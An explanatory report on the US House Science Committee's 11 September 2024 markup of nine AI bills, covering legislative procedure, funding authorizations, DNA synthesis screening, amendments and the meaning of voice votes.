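# The House Science Committee's markup of nine AI bills in September 2024

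## How the nine bills came before the committee

On 11 September 2024, the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology of the US House of Representatives approved nine bills on artificial intelligence (AI) in a session of about ninety minutes. All nine passed by voice vote, FedScoop reported in *Legislation to codify NAIRR, authorize safety body among nine AI bills passed*, so members' individual votes were not recorded. Seven dealt with AI education, the AI workforce, small businesses, the documentation of AI systems and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The other two would have written into law the government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI, and a shared computing resource for AI researchers.

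### From a bill to a law

A committee vote is an early step in making a law. Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker, has a page on one of the nine bills, *Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act* (2024), that lists seven steps: introduction, referral, committee, House floor, Senate, resolving differences between the two chambers, and the President's signature. The bill completed the first three.

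Any House member can introduce a bill on any subject, and the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees with authority over that subject. Most bills go no further, because the committee's chair decides which ones get a hearing or a vote and need not act on the rest. A bill the chair takes up goes to a markup, the meeting at which members debate the text, amend it and vote on it. An amendment can change one word or replace the whole text, in which case it is called an amendment in the nature of a substitute. If the members vote to send the resulting bill to the full House, they have "ordered it reported".

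The committee then files a written report and the bill goes on a calendar, a list from which the majority party's leaders choose what the House will debate, and they can leave a bill there. They usually bring up bills with little opposition under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that limits debate, allows no floor amendments and needs a two-thirds majority. The Senate then has to pass the same text, or pass its own version and negotiate, and the President has to sign. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and its unfinished bills expired.

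### Permission to spend and money to spend

Some of the nine bills named sums of money, but none would have provided any. In Congress, an authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it up to some amount. A separate law, called an appropriation, provides the money, and appropriators can grant the full amount, part of it or nothing.

H.R. 9194, the *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024), authorized $5 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2029, or $25 million in all, for work on DNA screening at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The money came out of the authorization for NIST's laboratories instead of adding to it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expected NIST to spend $23 million by the end of 2029 and $2 million later, according to the summary in LegiStorm's *Nucleic Acid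 Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2024). Those figures hold only if appropriators provide the whole $25 million. They could provide less or nothing, and NIST would still have a legal duty to do the work if the bill were enacted.

The amounts varied widely from bill to bill. For H.R. 9466, on the documentation of AI systems, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) put the cost at about $1 million over five years. For the computing resource, the committee approved a substitute text that authorized $430 million a year for six years, or nearly $2.6 billion; the original bill had named no sum. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) pointed out that Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. FedScoop noted that Congress had just cut NIST's budget by nearly 12 percent, even as the AI Safety Institute received its first $10 million.

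### Why the bills offered grants and guidance

The work in the nine bills would have fallen mainly to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST. NSF funds research, much of it at universities, and science education. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and helps develop voluntary technical standards. Neither agency can tell a company how to build or sell an AI system. The Science Committee writes the laws that govern both agencies but has no comparable authority over those that regulate business, so its members can act on AI through grants, research programs and voluntary standards.

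A bill that imposed requirements on companies would usually go to another committee, or to two committees, and the second could delay it by not acting. The Congressional Record (2024), the official account of proceedings, shows how bills were divided on 30 July. H.R. 9187, a bill to change the liability law for online platforms to combat cyberstalking and "digital forgeries", went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. H.R. 9197, under which NIST would develop AI resources for small businesses, went to the Science Committee alone. The other eight bills in the September package also went only to the Science Committee.

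The drafting fits this division of labor. Under the *AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), NIST would write "voluntary guidance" and could not require anyone to use a particular product. Under the *LIFT AI Act* (2024), on AI lessons in schools, NSF "may make awards" but would not have to. The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), H.R. 9497, which covered the AI Safety Institute's work, ruled out any new regulatory authority. It also barred agencies at every level of government from using what a company shared with NIST under the bill to regulate that company. The sponsors chose to include this second limit, which no rule about committee jurisdiction required.

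### The year before the markup

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the oldest of the nine bills, the CREATE AI Act, on 28 July 2023. ProPublica's *H.R.5077* (2023) lists 55 cosponsors, 47 of them Democrats. The bill would have established the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power and data. The Biden administration went ahead without the bill, and in January 2024 NSF began running a NAIRR pilot, which Axios reported was planned to last two years and to offer software and training as well. By September the bill was therefore a way to keep an existing program going.

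Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced a bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence on 20 February 2024. Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) reported that a year of forums and proposals had produced no legislation. Each leader appointed twelve members from the committees with a stake in AI, according to the Office of the Speaker (2024). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. The task force was to write a report with recommendations but no bills, as GZERO Media noted in *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, so any legislation would have to come from the ordinary committees.

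*House forms new task force to tackle AI* (Nextgov, 2024) reported that the task force included members of the Science Committee. Task force members Obernolte and Lieu together led H.R. 9497, one of the bills in the September package. Lieu also cosponsored H.R. 9466, and BillTrack50 lists Obernolte among the cosponsors of the CREATE AI Act. The committee did not wait for the task force's report, which came out in December, before taking up its bills.

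The Senate Commerce Committee acted before the House committee, though it had delays too. It planned to take up the CREATE AI Act and a bill on the AI Safety Institute in May 2024 but pulled them, according to DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024). On 31 July it approved both, along with eight other AI bills (Mintz, *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, 2024). The ten included an NSF education bill and a small-business bill, so at least four of the nine House bills had a related Senate bill. At the same session, as Axios reported in *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024), the committee approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. The House Science Committee has a narrower remit and does not handle bills of that kind.

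The Senate session saw more disagreement than the House one would. The CREATE AI Act passed 19 to 7 in a recorded vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024). Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, attacked the role that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given NIST, which Cruz saw as guiding agencies and companies toward "standards by which to regulate AI". Cruz said the bill on the institute "codifies a radical AI Safety Institute", MeriTalk reported. The main conservative argument against treating NIST's work as harmless is that a regulator or court may later apply guidance that was voluntary when it was published. The clause in H.R. 9497 on information from companies addresses part of that worry, but it does not stop a regulator from using a published standard. Cruz also threatened to oppose the Senate bills on the floor unless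 their sponsors amended them, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter August 2 2024* (2024).

Members introduced the first four House bills on 30 July, during the summer recess and the day before that Senate vote (Congressional Record, 2024). The *NSF AI Education Act of 2024* (2024) and the *Expanding AI Voices Act* (2024) followed on 23 August. Members introduced H.R. 9466 on Friday 6 September and H.R. 9497 on Monday 9 September, two days before the markup.

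The committee was in a hurry because the election was on 5 November. The law firm Mintz, which followed the Senate's AI bills, judged in August that they were unlikely to pass in that Congress. It guessed that the Senate's leaders would try to attach AI provisions to a year-end bill that had to pass. Axios was more hopeful and took the House markup as a sign that lawmakers wanted to move on AI that year. These views are compatible, because negotiators over a year-end bill need finished text with support from both parties, and a markup is one way to produce it.

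### Lucas, Lofgren and the groups outside

Frank Lucas, a Republican from Oklahoma, chaired the committee. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from California, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. They worked together closely. They had jointly introduced the Workforce for AI Trust Act, and both put their names to H.R. 9497. In the committee's release after the session, Lofgren called the committee "an island of sanity in the current Congressional climate".

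Lucas and Lofgren presented the package differently. In his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, Lucas promised that the bills "don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements" and spoke of American businesses, workers and global competition. Lofgren (2024), in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement for Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills*, talked about "challenges and opportunities" and named safety among the bills' subjects. The contrast is clearest in their descriptions of the *Expanding AI Voices Act*. Lucas said it would take AI research beyond the top 100 research universities and draw on students "from every zip code". Lofgren said it would bring in historically Black colleges and universities, minority-serving institutions and tribal colleges, and make AI "more fair and equitable". Both were right, since the act makes all of these institutions eligible.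 Much of the package's bipartisanship worked this way, with each party able to defend the bills to its constituents for its own reasons.

Outside groups mostly asked the committee to advance the bills. Engine, a nonprofit that represents technology startups, wrote to Lucas and Lofgren the day before the markup, in a letter headed *Sept. 11 markup of significant AI legislation* (2024). It argued that startups are short of the computing power, data and skilled people needed to build AI, and that the NAIRR and the education bills would ease the shortage. It also said startups rely on published standards when developing products, so it wanted NIST to write guidance with small companies in mind. Engine backed five bills by number and asked the committee to avoid "unintended consequences to startups". It did not name H.R. 9466 or H.R. 9497, though it praised voluntary standards in general.

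The House Science Committee's page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists larger companies among the bill's endorsers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Scale AI. The committee's page *H.R. 9466, the AI Development Practices Act* (2024) lists only two endorsers for the documentation bill: the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety legislation, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. These two groups seldom want the same law, but they probably found it easier to agree on this bill because it doesn't require companies to do anything.

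### The nine bills

Republicans led five of the bills and Democrats four, each with a partner from the other party. Lofgren's prepared statement credited H.R. 9466 to Obernolte and Lieu, but the bill's text and Lucas both named Indiana Republican Jim Baird and Lieu. The committee's release called H.R. 9194 the Nucleic Acid "Screening" for Biosecurity Act, but the text as introduced has "Standards".

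| Bill | Name | Lead sponsors | Main agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 5077 | CREATE AI Act | Anna Eshoo (D), Michael McCaul (R) | NSF |
| H.R. 9194 | Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act | Yadira Caraveo (D), Rich McCormick (R) | NIST |
| H.R. 9197 | Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act | Mike Collins (R), Haley Stevens (D) | NIST |
| H.R. 9211 | LIFT AI Act | Thomas Kean Jr. (R), Gabe Amo (D) | NSF |
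| H.R. 9215 | Workforce for AI Trust Act | Zoe Lofgren (D), Frank Lucas (R) | NSF and NIST |
| H.R. 9402 | NSF AI Education Act | Vince Fong (R), Andrea Salinas (D) | NSF |
| H.R. 9403 | Expanding AI Voices Act | Valerie Foushee (D), Frank Lucas (R) | NSF |
| H.R. 9466 | AI Development Practices Act | Jim Baird (R), Ted Lieu (D) | NIST |
| H.R. 9497 | AI Advancement and Reliability Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Ted Lieu (D) | NIST |

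## What the seven education, workforce, standards and biosecurity bills would have done

Before the committee amended four of them, the seven bills differed most in how much choice they left to NSF and NIST. The education bills mostly used "may", which permits an agency to act but doesn't require it to. The three bills written for NIST alone used "shall", which imposes a duty, though in two of them the duty applied only if Congress supplied the money. Only the bill on DNA screening named a sum.

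### Education and the AI workforce

The NSF AI Education Act was the broadest of the education bills. It would have let NSF pay tuition, fees and a stipend for undergraduate and graduate students of AI for up to five years. Community college students could qualify, and NSF could favor students learning to teach AI or to apply it in manufacturing or farming. Fellowships of up to a year would have let teachers and school counselors train in partnership with companies and let people from industry teach students. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents could hold these awards.

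The bill's main provision would have required NSF, if Congress provided the money, to name "up to eight" community colleges and technical schools as Centers of AI Excellence. Each school would have needed at least one partner, such as a company, a university, a state government or a workforce organization. The centers would then have published advice on teaching AI, running AI research at similar schools and getting students into jobs. Because "up to eight" sets no minimum, NSF could probably have complied by naming one or two.

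The bill would have allowed NSF to fund, but not required it to fund, research on teaching models, tools and materials for low-income, rural and Tribal students from pre-kindergarten to grade 12. It contained no national framework for teaching AI. Lofgren told the committee that the bill "directs NSF to create and maintain AI learning initiatives", which is stronger than most of the text. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9402, NSF AI Education Act of 2024* (2024) gives no estimate of what appropriators would have had to spend. The bill specified no sum and made many awards optional, so its cost would have depended mostly on later decisions by NSF and Congress.

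The LIFT AI Act was shorter and concerned only schools. It would have let NSF make competitive awards to colleges and nonprofits for research on K-12 AI literacy. Recipients could have written curricula, designed courses for teachers, built hands-on learning tools and developed ways to measure what students had learned. School districts could have taken part but could not have received the awards themselves. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9211, LIFT AI Act* (2024) also does not estimate the spending.

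The bill defined AI literacy as the "age-appropriate knowledge and ability" to use AI effectively, interpret its outputs critically, solve problems "in an AI-enabled world" and use AI safely and ethically. A student could meet this definition without knowing how to build an AI system. The bill also included a non-binding recommendation to focus on skills likely to stay relevant as the technology changed.

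Under the bill, NSF would have paid researchers to write lessons and tests, but schools would not have had to use them. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* (2024) credits the bill with teaching students to use AI safely and ethically, but any such effect would have been indirect.

Lofgren and Lucas's *Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2024) would have let NSF fund graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for up to three years to study how to build ethical and responsible practices into AI systems. Fellows could have come from any discipline, including the social sciences and humanities, but they would have had to explain how they would work alongside AI researchers at their host institution.

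The same bill would have required NSF to include specialists in fields such as ethics, law and linguistics on the panels of outside researchers that judge AI grant proposals, "as practicable and appropriate". That qualification would have left NSF plenty of room to decide when such specialists were needed.

Under the bill, NIST would have supported training for careers in AI risk management, including the testing of AI systems, and guidance describing the tasks, skills and job titles in those careers. An employer could have used the guidance to write the job description for its first AI risk manager, and a college could have used it to plan a course. The bill set no deadline for the training or the guidance.

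The House Science Committee Democrats' *H.R. 9215, the Workforce for AI Trust Act* (2024) includes endorsements from supporters who liked the bill for different reasons. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with many government clients, praised its inclusion of the humanities and ethics. SeedAI, a nonprofit, hoped it would widen a "narrow pipeline of talent". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought it would bring more technical AI experts into the government's science agencies. The bill's text only partly supports the institute's view, because a fellowship could include a temporary post at an agency but the bill created no permanent jobs there.

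The Expanding AI Voices Act would have required NSF to make competitive awards to build up AI research, education and training at colleges and nonprofit organizations. The 100 universities with the most federal research spending could not have applied, unless they were historically Black colleges, minority-serving institutions or tribal colleges.

A recipient could use the money to recruit faculty, start a research program or prepare graduates for advanced study in AI. The recipient could also "provide or broker" access to computing power, data and software engineers, so a college with no computing cluster could pay to use someone else's. Groups of institutions could form partnerships with companies, government agencies and the AI research institutes that NSF already funded.

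According to the Office of Rep. Foushee (2024), the bill would "codify and expand" ExpandAI, an NSF program that funds projects to build AI research capacity at institutions with little of it. Codifying a program means writing it into law. An agency can usually close a program it chose to create, but only Congress can repeal a duty set by law.

The bill does not mention ExpandAI, but it would have required NSF to ensure that the new awards did not duplicate existing programs. NSF might have counted ExpandAI as the required program, or kept it separate and designed the new awards to avoid overlap. The bill would have protected the existence of a program like ExpandAI but not its budget, because it set no minimum number or size of awards.

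### Help for small firms and documentation for AI systems

Under the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act, NIST would have had to "develop or identify" resources to help small businesses understand and adopt AI, if Congress provided the money. The resources could have included standards, benchmarks and step-by-step procedures. They would have had to include case studies from businesses of different sizes and types, without favoring a particular technology. Because NIST could "identify" resources, it could have met part of the duty by collecting good existing material.

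NIST would have worked with the Small Business Administration, whose partner organizations advise small firms, to distribute the resources. Businesses would not have been required to use them. NIST would have had to review the resources within two years of enactment and every two years after that. A report to Congress, due within four years, would have included feedback from the businesses and any recommendations for further action.

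Collins argued at the session that small firms often cannot develop or use AI on their own and so fall behind large ones, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Stevens named NIST's cybersecurity program for small businesses as the model. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, endorsed the bill because it would help small firms feel able to use AI "safely and securely". Guidance can help an owner choose a suitable tool, but it does not pay for the tool or for someone to run it.

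The AI Development Practices Act would have required NIST, if Congress provided the money, to write voluntary guidance on developing, releasing and assessing AI systems. As part of this work, NIST would have catalogued the ways developers describe their systems to others and recommended how to use each method.

The catalogue could cover the data used to train and test a system: how much there is, where it came from, how the developer filtered it, and whether it contains personal information or other people's intellectual property. It could also cover the system's size, design and capabilities, its known limitations, and the uses for which it is or isn't suitable. Another possible entry was red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or produce something harmful. The bill let NIST decide which of these practices to include.

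In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, Lucas compared the result to nutrition labels, which "quickly convey standardized information about food". The comparison explains the aim well, because a buyer could compare two AI systems more easily if both developers reported the same facts in the same way. But federal law requires nutrition labels on most packaged food and prescribes their format, while the bill required neither a label nor a single format. A developer that wanted to withhold information could have ignored the guidance.

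NIST would also have had to define methods for setting "reasonable risk tolerances", meaning how much risk is acceptable when someone uses AI for a given purpose. The risks could be to national security, economic opportunity or constitutional rights. This is harder than listing documentation practices, because people who agree on the facts about a system can still disagree about how much risk to accept. The Congressional Budget Office expected the whole bill to need one NIST employee, at an average cost of $270,000 in 2025. NIST would have had 18 months from enactment to brief the House and Senate committees that oversee it.

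### How companies screen DNA orders

The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act concerned companies that make nucleic acids (DNA and RNA, the molecules that carry genetic information) to order. Researchers who need a particular piece of DNA often send the sequence of its chemical units to one of these companies, which makes the molecule and ships it. Medical research depends on this service, but a customer could also use it to obtain parts of a dangerous virus or the gene for a toxin.

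A company that screens its orders checks both the sequence and the customer. Software first compares the sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", which come from known pathogens and toxins. Different DNA sequences can encode the same protein, so good software also works out which protein the order would produce and checks it against the database.

Harmful microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match does not prove that an order is dangerous, and a specialist reviews the flagged orders. The company also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is real and whether they have a plausible reason to want the sequence. It can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse.

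AI design tools can make this system less reliable because the software looks for sequences similar to those in its database. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and proteins with different sequences can fold into similar shapes. An AI tool can therefore propose a version of a known protein that has a substantially different sequence but is meant to do the same thing. If the original is a toxin, the software may miss the new version. The company could flag weaker matches, but its specialists would then have to examine many more harmless orders.

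Caraveo, a doctor, made the same connection at the markup, saying the challenge would grow as AI systems became better at designing complex sequences, according to Hendrix's transcript. Lucas focused on synthesis instead, saying that AI was "revolutionizing how we synthesize these molecules". Caraveo described the screening problem more precisely, because a company can make an AI-designed sequence with the same equipment it uses for any other order, but its software may not recognize what the sequence does.

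### What NIST would have had to do about screening

The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act would have required NIST to do measurement research on screening, starting with tests to make it more accurate and reliable. Screening software can miss a dangerous sequence or flag a harmless one, and reducing one kind of error may increase the other. To compare two programs fairly, a tester must run both on the same sequences and already know which are dangerous. NIST does this kind of work in many other fields.

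The bill would also have required NIST to develop best practices for protecting the databases. A list of dangerous sequences helps companies screen orders, but it could also help someone find a dangerous sequence to order, or try to design one that isn't on the list. The bill therefore covered "security and access controls" as well as data management.

The bill would also have had NIST work on methods and standards for conformity assessment, which means checking whether a product or service meets a standard. For example, an outside laboratory might send a company test orders and certify it if it caught enough of the dangerous ones. A university could then tell which companies screen well and which only claim to. The bill would not have made NIST an inspector. NIST would also have written technical guidance on setting up screening and looked for ways to measure whether these efforts were working.

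The bill would have required NIST to convene a consortium of companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and customers to guide the research. Its members would have agreed on priorities and best practices for screening purchases of synthetic DNA and RNA, and drawn up plans for NIST's research. NIST would have had to report the consortium's findings to Congress within 18 months of its first meeting. The bill set no date for that meeting, so holding it late would have delayed the report. The bill would have authorized $5 million a year for all this work.

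The bill mentions AI only once, in a separate provision that would have added the risks of engineering biology, including those from AI, to NIST's existing work. DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) therefore describes it as not specifically an AI bill. The Information Technology Industry Council wrote to the committee in support of the other eight bills and did not mention this one. The screening provisions would not have required NIST to test software against AI-designed sequences, though NIST's general duty to improve accuracy would have given it good reason to.

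The bill would not have required companies to screen their orders, or required customers to choose companies that did. The House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* gives the bill's title with the word "Screening" in it, which could suggest otherwise.

### The argument over voluntary screening

The committee's Republicans saw the lack of mandates as a strength. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says the version introduced in 2025 would strengthen "biosecurity without regulation" and protect innovation. A one-page committee summary calls the approach "proactive and balanced". Caraveo, a Democrat, had similarly argued in 2024 that standards could reduce the risks while preserving the benefits of the research.

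The Center for AI Policy supported the bill because it considered biological risk "the deadliest near-term threat posed by AI." It argued that preventing someone from making a virus is much easier than stopping its spread. It acknowledged that the standards would be voluntary but expected the vast majority of biology labs to follow them, out of self-interest and under pressure from federal grantmakers.

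Many of the researchers who buy synthetic DNA rely on federal grants. If the government required grant recipients to buy only from companies that screen, companies that do not screen would lose those sales. NIST's standards would help by giving the government a clear definition of adequate screening to use in that requirement. The White House's science office had already published a framework for such a requirement in April 2024.

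Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) argues in detail for this approach. The advocacy group wanted the condition to cover all federal research funding that involves synthetic DNA and to apply to whole organizations instead of single projects, which it expected would lead companies to adopt screening quickly. It also wanted Congress to write the condition into law, because companies have less reason to invest in screening if the next administration may drop the rule. H.R. 9194 contained no such condition, so the pressure the Center for AI Policy was counting on would have had to come from somewhere else.

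The main objection is that even a strict grant condition doesn't cover some sellers. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that companies such as Twist Bioscience screen every order but that screening remains voluntary. A person planning an attack is unlikely to depend on a federal grant and needs only one company that doesn't screen. Screening also costs money, so a company that skips it can charge less and may attract honest customers too.

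Some of the companies that would have to comply have supported firmer rules. The Office of Rep. Julia Brownley's *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research* lists the biotechnology companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks among the backers of a congressional letter that sought more safeguards, including screening. The Center for AI Policy also backed the letter. Support from a company that already screens is not surprising, because a general requirement would take away the advantage of competitors that don't.

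Others have asked for a legal requirement. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* sets out an appeal to US lawmakers, with supporters ranging from the heads of major AI companies to AI skeptics. They wanted companies to screen orders and keep records of them. Records could help an investigator trace a dangerous sequence, or notice that a customer had ordered it in several harmless-looking pieces.

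NTI (2025) recommended that Congress require federally funded researchers to buy from companies with robust screening. It noted that the White House had also judged voluntary adherence insufficient in its 2025 AI Action Plan.

The objection is strong if the bill was meant to close the gap by itself. But a law that made screening compulsory would still need a way to tell good screening from bad, or a company could comply by running software that catches very little. The work in H.R. 9194 would therefore have been useful whether screening was voluntary or compulsory. As the National Law Review describes it, a Senate bill from January 2026 would require the Department of Commerce to make companies screen orders and customers, and would also have NIST provide a place to test biosecurity tools.

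## The session of 11 September 2024: amendments, disputes and votes

The committee met from 10:00 to 11:30 a.m. Lucas called up the bills one at a time. For eight of the nine, the lead sponsor explained the bill, a supporter from the other party followed, and Lucas then took any amendments that members had filed in advance. Anna Eshoo, who led the CREATE AI Act, did not speak at the session, so Lofgren explained a substitute text for that bill and entered Eshoo's written statement into the record. Lucas asked for further amendments before each final vote, but nobody offered any.

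Members had settled most questions before the session. According to Hendrix's transcript, Lofgren said at the start that they had worked to reach "bipartisan consensus on each one of these bills" and on every amendment to come, and she asked for short speeches. The preparation was hurried, and the last draft of Summer Lee's amendment to the NSF AI Education Act is time-stamped 3 p.m. on 10 September, nineteen hours before the session opened.

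### The ten amendments

Six Democrats wrote the ten amendments: Lofgren, Stevens, Lee of Pennsylvania, Emilia Sykes of Ohio, Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon and Sean Casten of Illinois. The numbers in the table identify drafts, not the order of debate.

| Amendment | Bill | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sykes 69 | H.R. 9197, small business | Adds AI to the work of NIST's manufacturing extension program | Passed |
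| Bonamici 112 | H.R. 9211, LIFT AI | Adds training for educators on bias, ethics and privacy | Passed |
| Lee 90 | H.R. 9402, NSF AI education | Adds HBCUs and minority-serving institutions to NSF's priorities for outreach | Passed |
| Bonamici 113 | H.R. 9402, NSF AI education | Encourages student competitions and hackathons | Passed |
| Casten 148 | H.R. 9403, Expanding AI Voices | Adds labor organizations as possible partners | Passed |
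| Lofgren 41 | H.R. 5077, CREATE AI | Replaces the whole text of the NAIRR bill | Passed |
| Bonamici 111 | H.R. 5077, CREATE AI | Makes five wording changes to Lofgren's substitute | Passed |
| Casten 149 | H.R. 9497, AI Safety Institute | Adds labor organizations as collaborators | Passed |
| Stevens 67 | H.R. 9497, AI Safety Institute | Adds privacy and confidentiality to the areas of focus | Passed |
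| Stevens 68 | H.R. 9497, AI Safety Institute | Removes the $10 million funding figure | Withdrawn |

No one offered amendments to the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, the Workforce for AI Trust Act or the AI Development Practices Act. Lucas and Lofgren had written the workforce bill together, and Lucas joked that the two of them "would take careful note" of anyone who tried to amend it.

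Most of the changes to the education and small-business bills were modest. H.R. 9402 already gave priority in outreach to tribal colleges and rural institutions. Lee's *Amendment to H.R. 9402* (2024) inserted seven words to add historically Black colleges and universities (HBCUs) and minority-serving institutions. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who offered it on Lee's behalf, said it would bring outreach to institutions that normally would not apply for NSF's money. More outreach could produce more applications, but it would not improve an applicant's chance of winning funding.

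Bonamici's *Amendment to H.R. 9402* (2024) was weaker still. It provided that NSF "may seek to increase opportunities to support" student competitions and hackathons through its existing programs and prize powers. NSF could already hold such competitions, and the amendment did not require it to. Bonamici compared the idea to Congress's app contest for students and hoped such events would draw students into careers they might otherwise overlook.

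Sykes's *Amendment to H.R. 9197* (2024) would have required NIST to "continue to support" small and medium-sized manufacturers in adopting new technology, including AI. NIST's Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership advises these firms through regional centers, and Ohio has six of its partner organizations. The amendment would also have added AI training to a list of services in the law that governs the program. Rep. Sykes' office, in *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee Passes Rep. Sykes' Amendment* (2024), said this would ensure that the centers had the resources they needed. But the amendment authorized no money, so a center might have had to pay for AI training from its existing funding.

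The change to the LIFT AI Act was more substantive. Bonamici's *Amendment to H.R. 9211* (2024) would have let NSF fund training to help educators find bias in AI tools, discuss ethical concerns and protect privacy. It also added superintendents, who run school districts, to the bill's list of school leaders. The original bill had treated safe and ethical use mainly as a subject for students, and the amendment extended it to the adults who decide how a school uses AI.

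Casten offered amendments to include labor organizations in two bills. Casten's *Amendment to H.R. 9403* (2024) let them join the research partnerships in the Expanding AI Voices Act, and Casten's *Amendment to H.R. 9497* (2024) gave them a place in the AI Safety Institute's work and in the consortium that advises it. Casten argued that nobody can predict where AI will go but that it will change the future of work. Casten also pointed out that the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, already belonged to the consortium. The second amendment would therefore mostly have written an existing practice into law.

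Lofgren's substitute for the NAIRR bill gave NSF more flexibility, fitted the program into existing interagency arrangements, and encouraged partnerships outside the federal government. Bonamici's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024) then made small corrections that the White House science office had requested, such as changing "access" to "access or links". On the institute bill, Stevens argued that nobody can build good AI without good data, and that the institute's research should therefore include privacy. Lofgren agreed, noting that some generative AI systems can leak sensitive data.

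### Why every amendment came from a Democrat

The majority's staff can negotiate a bill's text before the markup, so a Republican who wanted a change had a good chance of getting it in early. The list is therefore not a record of nine Democratic victories over a Republican majority. Democrats also had a good chance of getting changes in early, since they led or co-led every bill, but an amendment let a minority member contribute publicly and take credit for it at home. Sykes's office announced the manufacturing amendment two days after the session.

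Republicans did sometimes offer amendments in this committee. On 25 September, it took up a bill on AI at the Department of Energy. House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720* lists an amendment to that bill by Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, alongside Democratic ones. Even on 11 September, Bonamici called the amendment on student competitions bipartisan and thanked a colleague for joining it. This was almost certainly Kean, the New Jersey Republican, whose name the transcript spells "Kane".

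The Republicans gave up little by agreeing. Nearly all the changes added a permitted use of money, a possible partner or a topic to study, and none imposed a duty on companies. But the Republicans also accepted language about bias, minority-serving institutions and unions that some Republicans elsewhere might have fought, and none of them spoke against it.

Foushee, the Democratic sponsor of the Expanding AI Voices Act, said that AI has great promise but that its benefits may go mainly to the communities that develop it. Lucas, the chairman, then spoke for the bill and made the same argument in the same order, warning that AI could worsen existing disparities and leave behind "underserved and under-resourced communities and institutions". The speeches are so similar that the two members' staffs probably worked from a shared draft. Foushee also discussed bias and civil rights, and cited an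 AI laboratory at North Carolina Central University, an HBCU in Foushee's district. Lucas returned to the opening statement's theme of zip codes, which also applies to rural Oklahoma.

Other sponsors gave local reasons for supporting the bills. Vince Fong named Fresno State and Cal State Bakersfield as places where students might get scholarships, and Andrea Salinas, the Oregon Democrat who co-led the same bill, named Oregon Tech. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, had visited a high school of just under 750 students on the first day of the school year and found students and teachers using AI. Kean, who led the LIFT AI Act with Amo, talked instead about foreign adversaries and the public's need to understand AI.

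### What the voice votes can show

In a voice vote, the chair asks for the ayes and then the noes and announces which side seems to have won. Members who doubt the result, or want opponents to go on record, can ask for a recorded vote. Nobody requested one on 11 September for any of the nine bills or the nine amendments that came to a vote. This is good evidence that no group on the committee wanted a fight over them.

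A voice vote is weak evidence of how many members liked a bill, because it leaves no count of the people in the room and a member can stay silent or say no quietly. Members also had practical reasons to avoid recorded votes. Lucas announced at the outset that the committee would postpone any that members requested, and Lofgren hoped to "voice vote most of these bills" to finish on time.

The speeches give a better idea of who was committed to the package. Sixteen members spoke, nine Democrats and seven Republicans. All seven Republicans were lead sponsors or co-leaders of at least one of the bills. The committee had cast 38 votes on a NASA bill in July, so more than 20 members probably gave no public sign that morning of what they thought about AI.

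The July vote also shows that a recorded vote is not necessarily a sign of conflict. The committee approved the NASA bill 38 to 0 and passed 20 of the 24 amendments by voice, according to the Space Foundation's *Full Committee Markup of the NASA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (2024). House Science Committee Republicans list a 37 to 0 vote earlier that year on a bill about buying commercial satellite data. In June 2026 the committee again used recorded votes for AI bills and reported results of 29 to 0. House leaders can infer from a unanimous recorded vote, but not from voice votes like those of September 2024, that a bill is safe to bring up under the fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority.

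A recorded vote can also show opposition that a voice vote hides. Seven senators opposed the CREATE AI Act when the Senate Commerce Committee recorded its vote in July. If some House members had the same doubts, the voice vote made it easy for them not to say so.

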